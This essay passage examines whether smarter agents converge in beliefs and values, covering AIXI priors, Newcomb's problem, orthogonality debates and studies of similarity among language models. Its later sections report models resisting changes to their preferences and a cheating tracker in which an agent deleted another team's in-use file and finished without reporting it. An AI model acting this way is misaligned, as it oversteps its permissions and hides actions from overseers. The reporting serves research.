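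The choice of prior also affects which agents count as intelligent. One formal measure of intelligence averages an agent's rewards over all computable worlds, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure uses some priors, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence". So the claim that more intelligent agents come closer to the best strategy has no fixed meaning until somebody chooses a prior.

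One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that when all computable worlds are considered, no strategy dominates any other, so dominance can't be used to choose a strategy without a prior. For any strategy and any rival that acts differently at some point, some computable world gives the first strategy a reward of 1 forever from that point and gives the rival nothing, so the rival doesn't do at least as well in every world.

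These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the languages that produce them unnatural. It seems reasonable to hope that sensible agents would use better priors, but nobody has found a principled way to decide which languages are natural. One attempt was to rank languages by how easily they could simulate one another, but no stable ranking exists. Another idea is to accept only languages with a short translation into some reference language, but someone has to choose the reference language.

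### Becoming optimal in time

An agent that explored more would eventually try the right lever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent could learn to act optimally in every deterministic computable world. They used two tests. An agent passes the strong test if its future rewards approach the best possible. It passes the weak test if they do so on average over time, so it can keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

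No strategy passes the strong test if a computer can calculate how the agent discounts the future, as it can for all the familiar kinds of discounting. The proof compares two worlds. In the first, "up" always pays ½ and "down" pays nothing, so a successful agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". The second world is the same, except that after a long enough run of "down", every later "down" pays 1. An agent that has learned to act optimally in the first world will never discover this larger payment in the second.

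When the agent discounts at a constant rate, some strategies that explore in occasional, increasingly long bursts pass the weak test. But no computer program can carry out a strategy that passes. If one could, a world could run the same program and give the agent a reward of 0 for following it and 1 for doing anything else, so the agent would always get 0. If the agent looks further ahead in proportion to its age, no strategy passes the weak test, computable or not.

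To pass these tests, an agent must succeed even in worlds designed to make a particular agent fail, and there is no reason to think our universe is one of them. Learning works much better in finite worlds where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. In one such class of worlds, agents that use Bayes' rule and become ever more patient approach optimal behaviour.

But some real-world mistakes are permanent. An agent that falls into a pit it can't escape passes both tests, because from then on it does as well as any agent could from there. Two agents could therefore both become "optimal" even though one does well and the other stays in the pit.

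### Agents smaller than their world

AIXI is also separate from the world it is trying to understand. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to a very clever person playing a video game, who can hold the whole game in mind. A real agent is part of the world, smaller than it and made of the same materials, so it can't store a complete and accurate model of everything, including itself.

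*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops one limited version of AIXI from ever acting. Even a machine with enormous memory would have to leave out some detail of a universe that contained it, so it would be using Bayes' rule to compare hypotheses that were all wrong.

Suppose a coin is fair, but one learner considers only the possibilities that it lands heads 30 per cent or 60 per cent of the time. Another considers only 40 per cent or 80 per cent. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the evidence favours 60 per cent over 30 per cent by about 800 to 1, so the first learner becomes confident that the figure is 60 per cent. The second becomes even more confident that it is 40 per cent. Both saw the same flips and used the same rule to update their beliefs, and more flips will probably only make them more confident.

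A smarter learner would notice that its predictions kept being wrong and would add new hypotheses. This is a good reason to expect greater intelligence to make opinions about coins converge. Agents have more trouble improving their models of one another, because an agent's full model of a rival would have to include the rival's model of that agent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe. If such an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth, its predictions converge on the truth. The researchers design ideal agents that meet this condition even when they predict each other. This shows that mutual prediction need not be contradictory, but a physical agent would still have to leave parts of the universe out of its model.

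### A question that evidence may not settle

Agents could also agree on every fact and still disagree about how to choose. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

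Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Evidential decision theory, which recommended cooperating in Hofstadter's game, counts the player's choice as evidence of what is in the box:

- Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can still change. Let q be the probability that the closed box is full. The choice can't affect q now:

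- Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q.
- Taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000.

The two sides agree about the predictor's record and the contents of the boxes, and both want the money. They would even agree that in an experiment, people who took one box would usually leave richer. The causal theorist would answer that those people had found a full box and would have left with another $1,000 if they had taken both. It is hard to think of an observation that would change either side's mind.

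The disagreement affects the definition of a best strategy. E[U | π] could mean the average utility you should expect after learning that an agent follows π, or the average utility that following π would cause. The two are the same in most situations, but in Newcomb's problem, agents with the same goal and the same beliefs would follow different strategies depending on which meaning they used.

Experts still disagree about whether agents should reason causally or evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues describe causal decision theory as the more orthodox view, but the agents they design predict their own actions along with everything else and reason evidentially. The researchers argue that a preference for simple worlds supports evidential reasoning, since a world with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents. A causal theorist could accept this and still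 object that evidence about another agent's choice does not let anyone influence it.

Disagreement among today's experts is only weak evidence about much smarter agents. Philosophers have worked on Newcomb's problem for less than sixty years, and a cleverer mind might find a decisive argument. Agents with different theories also have some reason to act alike. A causal theorist that could change how it decides before the predictor examined it would make itself take one box, because the change would cause the predictor to put in the million. The two theories would then disagree mainly about predictions made before the change.

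### The same facts and opposite ends

Two agents that shared a prior, all their evidence and a decision theory would have the same opinion about everything, but they could still want opposite things. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", which has the same beliefs but treats a reward of r as 1 − r, so it tries to get as little reward as possible. Both agents expect the same results from every strategy, but they rank the strategies in opposite order. Any evidence that helps one of them plan also helps the other.

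When people already share an aim, agreeing about the facts leads them to agree about what to do. Both doctors want their patients to recover, so after ten recoveries both will probably prescribe the drug.

Different aims can also stop opinions from converging. Aumann's theorem assumes honesty, and rivals such as the paperclip and thumbtack AIs have a reason to bluff about their strength.

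## Moral reflection: whether thinking longer leads to the same ends

Two agents that agree on every fact can still want opposite things, unless some facts are about what is worth wanting. If such facts exist, a mind that kept learning might discover them and change its goals to fit. The argument for shared values must assume that good reasoning leads every mind to the same final goal.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. If it is true, cruelty could be wrong even if everybody approved of it. But moral realism alone doesn't imply that smart minds would share values. They would also have to discover the moral facts and be motivated to act on them. Knowing the facts may not be enough to motivate them, just as a smoker can know what cigarettes do to the lungs and keep smoking.

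### Finding out what is worth wanting

A critic of the orthogonality thesis on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks that a mind far smarter than any human would work out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The critic compares this to accepting evolution. We can imagine a mind that rejects evolution but reasons brilliantly about everything else, and a few clever creationists come close, but nobody would expect a mind far smarter than any human to remain a creationist. The critic also argues that such a mind would need calculus to take over the world, and that if it can discover mathematical truths, which nobody can see or touch, it should be able to discover moral ones.

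This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a brilliant paperclip maximiser must be likely because it is easy to imagine. But the comparison depends on how a mind would find out that it was wrong. A creationist will make bad predictions about fossils, and someone with mistaken rules of arithmetic will eventually contradict themselves. A paperclip maximiser could take people's steel while predicting exactly how much they would suffer, so it need not make either kind of mistake.

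A commenter compared possible beliefs to a giant spider's web with many clusters, each a set of beliefs that fit together as well as possible. Reasoning takes a mind to a cluster near its starting point. A mind that starts near a different cluster may never reach the true one if nothing marks it out in a way that every mind can recognise. The critic answered that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths. Even if it does, it is harder to know whether it would do the same for a mind with nothing like human moral intuitions. The critic gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50 per cent chance of being true.

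### Whether an AI would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to a common argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which would make it better than people in virtually every field. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. But a generally intelligent AI could also think about ethics, and people who do so sometimes change their goals.

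Müller and Cannon give the example of an AI that wants only to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that killing everyone is bad.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the AI can consider a claim without accepting it. It could consider whether killing everyone is bad, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent AI would be less likely to believe the claim about the moon, because it is false. Whether the moral claim is true depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false when the killings don't change the number of wins. If it means "breaks the Ten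 Commandments", the AI could accept the claim and still care only about Go.

Müller and Cannon list four ways an AI might fail to improve its goals. It might be unable to reflect on them, be able to but not do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They find all four implausible for a general intelligence because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström also rejects the first and last possibilities, and thinks it is unclear how often an AI would reflect. But he expects it to revise its goal only rarely, because it would judge any new goal by the old one, as the paperclip agent did when somebody offered to make it value diamonds. He also suggests that people are flexible partly because they don't clearly know what they want, so the comparison with people may not apply to a mind that clearly knows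 what it wants.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI which did this would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits this answer is slightly circular, since it assumes an AI can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is part of the dispute.

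### Knowing the truth and acting on it

For moral truth to change an AI's goal, Häggström thinks that three conditions must hold:

- An objectively true morality exists.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns it will act on it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If the first condition were 60 per cent likely, and each of the others were 60 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the combination would be only about 22 per cent likely.

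Häggström's third condition concerns an old dispute about motivation. Internalists think anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must have some motive not to do it, while externalists think a person could believe this and have no such motive. Even internalism is weaker than the third condition, because an agent with a slight aversion to killing might still kill to satisfy a much stronger desire for paperclips.

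If all three of Häggström's conditions held, the result might still be terrible for humans. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on it might convert all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever generated the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies would be used to produce pleasure. But people could insist on this only if they could choose the AI's values, which the three conditions rule out.

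### One resting point or many

Häggström, developing a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. A resting point is a goal that further reflection would not change. The orthogonality thesis suggests most goals are resting points, while the Tall Order suggests there is only one. There could also be a few resting points, or none. If there were none, goals would keep changing forever.

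Suppose an agent's goal is just the weight it gives to strangers' interests, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own). Each round of reflection moves that weight halfway to the nearest resting point, a weight that further reflection wouldn't change. If the only resting point is 0.7, an agent that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.4, then 0.55, then 0.625. If there are resting points at 0.2 and 0.8, the agent's starting weight determines which one it approaches.

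| Starting weight | Final weight if every goal is a resting point | Final weight with resting points at 0.2 and 0.8 | Final weight with one resting point at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With two resting points, agents that start at 0.10 and 0.49 end up agreeing, while agents that start at 0.49 and 0.51 move far apart. So two people coming to agree by thinking doesn't show that everyone would. Häggström says that if there were a moderate number of resting points, the main task for AI developers would be to work out which were desirable and give the AI a starting goal from which reflection would lead to one of them.

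The convergent morality thesis, a claim of this intermediate kind, holds that more than a tiny fraction of possible minds, including human ones, would want roughly the same things after enough reflection. The thesis doesn't require moral realism, because it only predicts where reflection leads. Even if there were no moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, minds that evolved in groups might reach similar values because they had faced similar problems. Moral realism doesn't guarantee the thesis either, because most minds might never discover the moral facts.

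The forum contributor who proposed the thesis argues that people can often reach moral conclusions that their former selves would find persuasive. The contributor also defers more to people who have thought about a moral question for longer, and more still if they are very clever. One commenter replies that this shows people share some assumptions and methods, but not enough for them to converge, and that conformity could explain part of the overlap.

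The contributor considers the thesis about 75 per cent likely, but this includes agreement reached through bargaining. The contributor gives only a 45 per cent chance that human reflection would lead to values some alien minds would share, a 40 per cent chance that each person would end up with significantly different values, and a 15 per cent chance that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens. The thesis also needs a way of counting possible minds, as did the claim that "most goals" favour gaining power.

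### What fully rational people would want

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, the philosopher Michael Smith argued that all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. Such agents have no false beliefs, know everything relevant, imagine their options vividly and have made their desires fit together. Smith thought that people have reasons for action only if this convergence would occur, and he saw grounds for some confidence that it would.

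One objection is that people have different tastes. Smith answered that tastes are part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, accepts that this may deal with tastes but thinks ideals are harder. He borrows the distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For Smith to be right, all rational agents would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also share the same ideals. Sobel observes that some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others treat it as a matter of taste. It is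 hard to think of a fact that would settle who is right.

Smith required convergence for two main reasons. He thought that without it, people discussing reasons would be talking about different things, and that a desire a person merely happened to have would be too arbitrary to justify anything. Sobel replies that two people can discuss whether a third has a reason to do something, because there is a fact about what she would want if she deliberated properly. He also accepts that arbitrary preferences can create reasons. His preference for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it, although he could be equally rational without that preference.

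*Converging on values* (1999) also gives several reasons to doubt Smith's prediction. In *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, Lenman argues that people can take their moral commitments seriously without expecting every rational agent to share them.

*Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a philosophy blog post, defends Smith by arguing that there is as much reason to expect convergence among fully coherent desires as among fully coherent a priori beliefs (those people can justify by thought alone). This challenges anyone who is sure of convergence in logic but dismisses it in ethics. A sceptic could doubt both, however, since nobody has found a way to choose a prior by logic alone.

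In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says he now thinks his earlier book's route to its theory of value leads to a "dead end". He had added the convergence requirement because people's desires can be general, coherent and unified and still seem idiosyncratic, which would have made morality relative to each person. So even in his own theory, knowledge and coherence did not obviously guarantee agreement. He still believes in objective moral requirements, but now tries to derive them from what it is to be an agent that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it.

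### Goals that an agent has to work out

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligent AI could not begin with a completely clear goal unless the goal was very simple. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open how small a clip can be, whether staples count, and whether clips count if nobody could ever use them because the AI had turned all the people and paper into more clips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal was.

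It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If it corrects the goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. In Petersen's solution, the agent tries to make its possible goals fit with one another and with its beliefs, and this coherence guides its reasoning without being a goal in itself.

Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. He begins with Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Like Parfit's man, Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care about the pain and cancel. To carry out her plan, she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future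 selves.

For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen therefore expects an AI to treat both as continuing its own project. The AI's designers gave it a purpose, just as it gives one to its successors, so he thinks it should also try to understand what the designers wanted. If they built it to make paperclips, for example, they presumably wanted the clips to hold paper, so it would make useful ones. Since the designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, the AI would end up trying to make everyone's goals fit together. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

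The step from successors to designers is the least convincing. An agent has a reason to pass its goal on to its successors, because that helps achieve the goal, but this gives it no reason to adopt its designer's goals. Humans have many desires because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and people who know this can use contraception without being incoherent. Coherence also seems compatible with terrible goals. Petersen cites Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

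Petersen makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, the AI might have nothing to work out and would still be dangerous. He puts the chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He summarises the argument in six steps, which would together be about 30 per cent likely if each had an 82 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it.

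*A testable approach to AI value alignment* relies on the related idea that an AI would have to investigate what a goal such as "promote human flourishing" involves. Its author treats making paperclips as a complete goal that needs no such investigation, which Petersen would dispute. Because the AI's final goal never changes, this approach avoids the problem of motivation but also offers no way to change an AI that wants something else.

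In the author's example of forced labour, the AI rejects it after learning that cooperation beats coercion in the long run, that people everywhere prefer autonomy and that exploitative societies are unstable. But if forced labour had turned out to be stable and productive, the facts about cooperation and stability would have counted in its favour. A word like "flourishing" might also have no single meaning, in which case two well-informed AIs could apply it differently without either being mistaken.

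The idea would look wrong by the author's test if capable models treated such words as arbitrary labels. The test could show how models interpret human goals, but even a good result wouldn't show that models that started with different goals would adopt human ones.

### Why present agreement may not last

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought asks whether most people with power would come to agree about what makes the future good, assuming nothing prevented them from bringing it about. It calls the hopeful answer WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational), meaning that most people with power would reach the correct moral view and be significantly motivated to act on it.

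They would also have to want whatever is best, even if it turned out to be something they didn't expect. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would keep doing it even after learning that something else was better, she wants to help the poor but doesn't have the more general motive that WAM-convergence requires.

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Forethought considers this weak evidence of convergence, partly because these things help with many different goals. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. But with much better technology, the first might aim for uniform bliss in which people had hardly any preferences left, and the second might see little value in such a life.

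People also have practical reasons to adopt the views of those around them. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. In cases like this, agreement spreads because of power and may have little to do with moral reflection.

Another reason for caution is that people haven't yet reflected very much. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. If two walkers' directions differ by 5 degrees, they will be less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but almost 9 miles apart after 100 miles. Future people might also diverge because they alter their own minds or take advice from AI systems with different personalities. However, the comparison assumes that reflection doesn't lead people towards the same views. If it does, more reflection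 would eventually bring them closer together.

The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy might suggest that moral reflection leads people to the same ends. But people who grew up with modern values will naturally see history as moving towards the right ones. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, and that advantage could disappear if human labour lost its economic value. Some past progress also depended on mistreated groups protesting, but farmed animals can't organise protests, and engineers could design digital minds that never complained.

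Forethought accepts that superintelligent advisers could correct many mistakes of fact and reasoning. But people might not want to follow their advice. Many people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after years of moral reflection, they would decide to spend the money on strangers.

### Whether or not there are moral facts

Forethought's main argument against expecting WAM-convergence applies whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves (internalism) or not (externalism). If moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably seem strange or even alien to most people, because nothing ensures that it matches what they already want. Under internalism, learning this view would motivate people to act against their own interests, so they might avoid learning it, as some people avoid hearing how much they should give to charity. Under externalism,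 they might learn it and carry on as before.

The point about avoidance is less persuasive than the one about externalism. People have to know roughly what a moral truth would demand before they can decide to avoid learning it, and some might discover it by accident or learn it as children. Forethought does think WAM-convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but far from guaranteed.

If moral realism is false, there is no independent moral truth for everyone to find. On one alternative view, what is right for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would want. This requires a method for idealising them, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they may move from their present values. People who come to this view because they doubt objective morality would find it hard to claim that one method is objectively correct. If each person chooses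 their own method, they will probably reach different results.

Two people who both concluded that only pleasure matters could still disagree about what pleasure is, which physical systems can feel it and which experiences are best. If there were 50 such questions, and they had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others, the chance that they would agree on all 50 would be about half of one per cent.

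Whether this matters depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Forethought believes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small moral differences could lead to large losses. Someone whose values were easier to satisfy could accept a future that other people designed for slightly different reasons.

*Should we expect moral convergence?*, a set of early notes, makes much the same argument and adds that human values reflect the kind of animal that happened to develop higher intelligence. Intelligent bees, lobsters or tigers would probably have different values. But if the author's favourite theory of ethics is right, different minds would move towards the same values. On this theory, anyone who has certain experiences can see directly that they are good, and anyone who wants to do the right thing will then want more of them.

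The author thinks this theory is almost certainly wrong, and it would not guarantee agreement even if it were right. If some unusual state of matter could produce experiences a hundred times better than any others, people who never tried it would miss most of the possible value. A paperclip maximiser that felt nothing could not learn about goodness this way, and even if it did find out what was good, it would have no reason to want to do the right thing.

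## Current AI models: whether more capable systems agree more

One way to test the argument for convergence is to put the same questions to hundreds of language models and compare their answers. If the argument is right, the more capable models should agree with one another more than the less capable ones do.

More capable AI models agree more with each other on several measures. But the models learn from much the same text, and their developers train them in similar ways, so they could agree without having discovered anything. Most of the studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

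### Right answers and shared mistakes

Two models that answer every exam question correctly will agree on every question. Agreement therefore rises with accuracy even if the models have nothing else in common. If two models' results are independent and each gets half the questions right, both will be right on 25 per cent of them. If each gets 90 per cent right, both will be right on 81 per cent. Researchers look at the models' mistakes to find out whether capable models are alike in any other way.

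Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 49 per cent and give the same wrong answer on another 3 per cent, so chance agreement is 52 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

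Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They compared only models from different developers, since a developer often builds one model from another. On both exams, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

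*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using results from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

More accurate models also agreed on more of their shared errors. According to the paper's statistical model of the Helm results, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60 per cent of their shared errors. The figure is about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52 per cent if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

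Two clever models may both get a question right because they understand it, since there is only one right answer to find. Understanding doesn't explain nearly as well why they would both choose the same one of three wrong answers. When two exam papers have the same mistakes, a teacher will suspect that the students used the same bad textbook or copied from each other.

This reasoning has limits because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Someone who knows very little about Australia might guess that its capital is Perth or Hobart, while someone who knows a bit more will hesitate between Canberra and Sydney. Better-informed people could therefore make fewer mistakes but agree more on the ones they make.

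Errors in the answer key can also make strong models appear to make more similar mistakes than weak ones, even when their real mistakes are no more alike. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question exam is wrong on 40 questions, and two strong models both give the true answer to all 40. They also both miss 60 other questions and choose the same wrong option on a third of those, or 20. Both are therefore marked wrong on 100 questions, and they give the same answer on 60 of them. Two weaker models also answer the 40 correctly, but both miss 400 other questions and again choose the same wrong option on a third. They give the same answer on about 173 of the 440 questions where both are marked wrong, or 39 per cent.

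Neither point explains why a model's origin matters. In the Hugging Face results, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company than if they were otherwise similar but came from different companies. Sharing a basic design added about 8 points. If insight were the only cause of agreement, it shouldn't matter who built two equally accurate models.

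The agreement between one pair of models on Helm is especially hard to explain by insight. When Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time. They were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, so a few unlucky guesses don't explain the agreement. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but a hidden one seems likely.

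### Questions with no right answer

Models can also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They gave 100 of these requests to a wide range of models and asked for 50 answers to each from every model. To measure how similar the answers were, they used a program to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

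Answers from different models were on average 71 to 82 per cent similar, depending on the pair. Two models from Alibaba wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, many compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

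The models could easily have learned the comparison of time to a river from books, so it would be odd to call it their discovery. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius made the comparison in the second century, and writers have repeated it ever since.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the effect is less dramatic than it looks. They labelled what each metaphor compared time to, and found that the answers fell into more than two groups. They also object to using answers to unrelated requests as the standard of comparison. Two essays about bees will probably both mention honey, even if the writers disagree, so they will look more alike than an essay about bees and a recipe for soup. Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison with unrelated answers as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

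Schaeffer and colleagues still found some similarity among the models' answers when they used a stricter comparison, but they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. This suggests that the similarity comes more from a shared default answer than from an inability to produce others.

People answering the same request also have to write about the same subject, so their answers are a useful baseline for judging how similar the models' answers are. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, compared the two on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were.

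Questions in decision theory are more relevant to the argument, because experts have thought hard about them and still disagree. In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tested models on questions with an answer that all decision theorists would accept, and on disputed questions, such as whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Models differed considerably on the disputed questions, but those that did better on the undisputed ones tended to favour evidential decision theory more.

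This is some of the better evidence for the convergence argument, because models that were more skilled at the subject tended to hold a particular opinion about it. But it doesn't show that the opinion is correct. The more skilled models may have learned from more of the same online discussions, and many people who write about Newcomb's problem online favour taking one box.

### Preferences between outcomes

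Shared mistakes and metaphors are weak evidence about values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure values directly in 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

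They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order and looked for scores that would fit the choices. In their model, each event x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores 1 point more than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

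The scores fitted larger models' choices better. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, like those of the person who kept paying to swap drinks. The largest models' preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three events.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are in proportion, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The more capable two models were, the more similar their scores tended to be, even across different families of models. The researchers call this utility convergence. It is the most direct evidence so far that more capable systems share values, as the argument predicts.

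However, high similarity can hide important disagreements. Suppose one model gives a new park a score of 2, a new library 1 and a flood −3, while another gives the park 1, the library 2 and the flood −3. Their cosine similarity is 13/14, or 0.93, largely because both give the flood the same low score. But if a town could afford only one building, the first model would favor the park and the second the library. Most political arguments are about choices like this one rather than outcomes that almost everyone dislikes.

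Measured similarity can also rise without any change in values. Suppose two small models have identical preferences but often misread the questions, so that half the variation in their scores is noise. Their measured similarity will be about 0.5. If two large models also have identical preferences but only a tenth of the variation in their scores is noise, their measured similarity will be about 0.9. In an extreme case, a small model always answers "A", so it appears indifferent between all the options once the researchers swap their order.

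Critics also doubt that answers to such questions reveal stable preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural preferences of leading models changed a great deal with the format of the question. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" also can't say it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this doubt by also asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models chose their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. The scores therefore seem to predict answers outside the original format, though not always.

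If the scores do measure values, some of them don't look like moral discoveries. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although the same model might deny this if asked directly. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences. This fits better with Bostrom's expectation that agents will protect their present goals than with the idea that smarter minds will exchange them for better ones.

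Most of the models took similar positions on 150 proposals for US policy, while a sample of politicians differed much more from one another. The comparison is only rough, because the researchers used a language model to simulate the politicians. But real politicians also disagree about these proposals, and it isn't plausible that the able ones are all on one side.

### Cheating by strong models

Models that give similar answers can still behave very differently when given a task. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished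 without reporting it.

The test has 25 scenarios, and the result is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The figures for the Claude and Grok models and for Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
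| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

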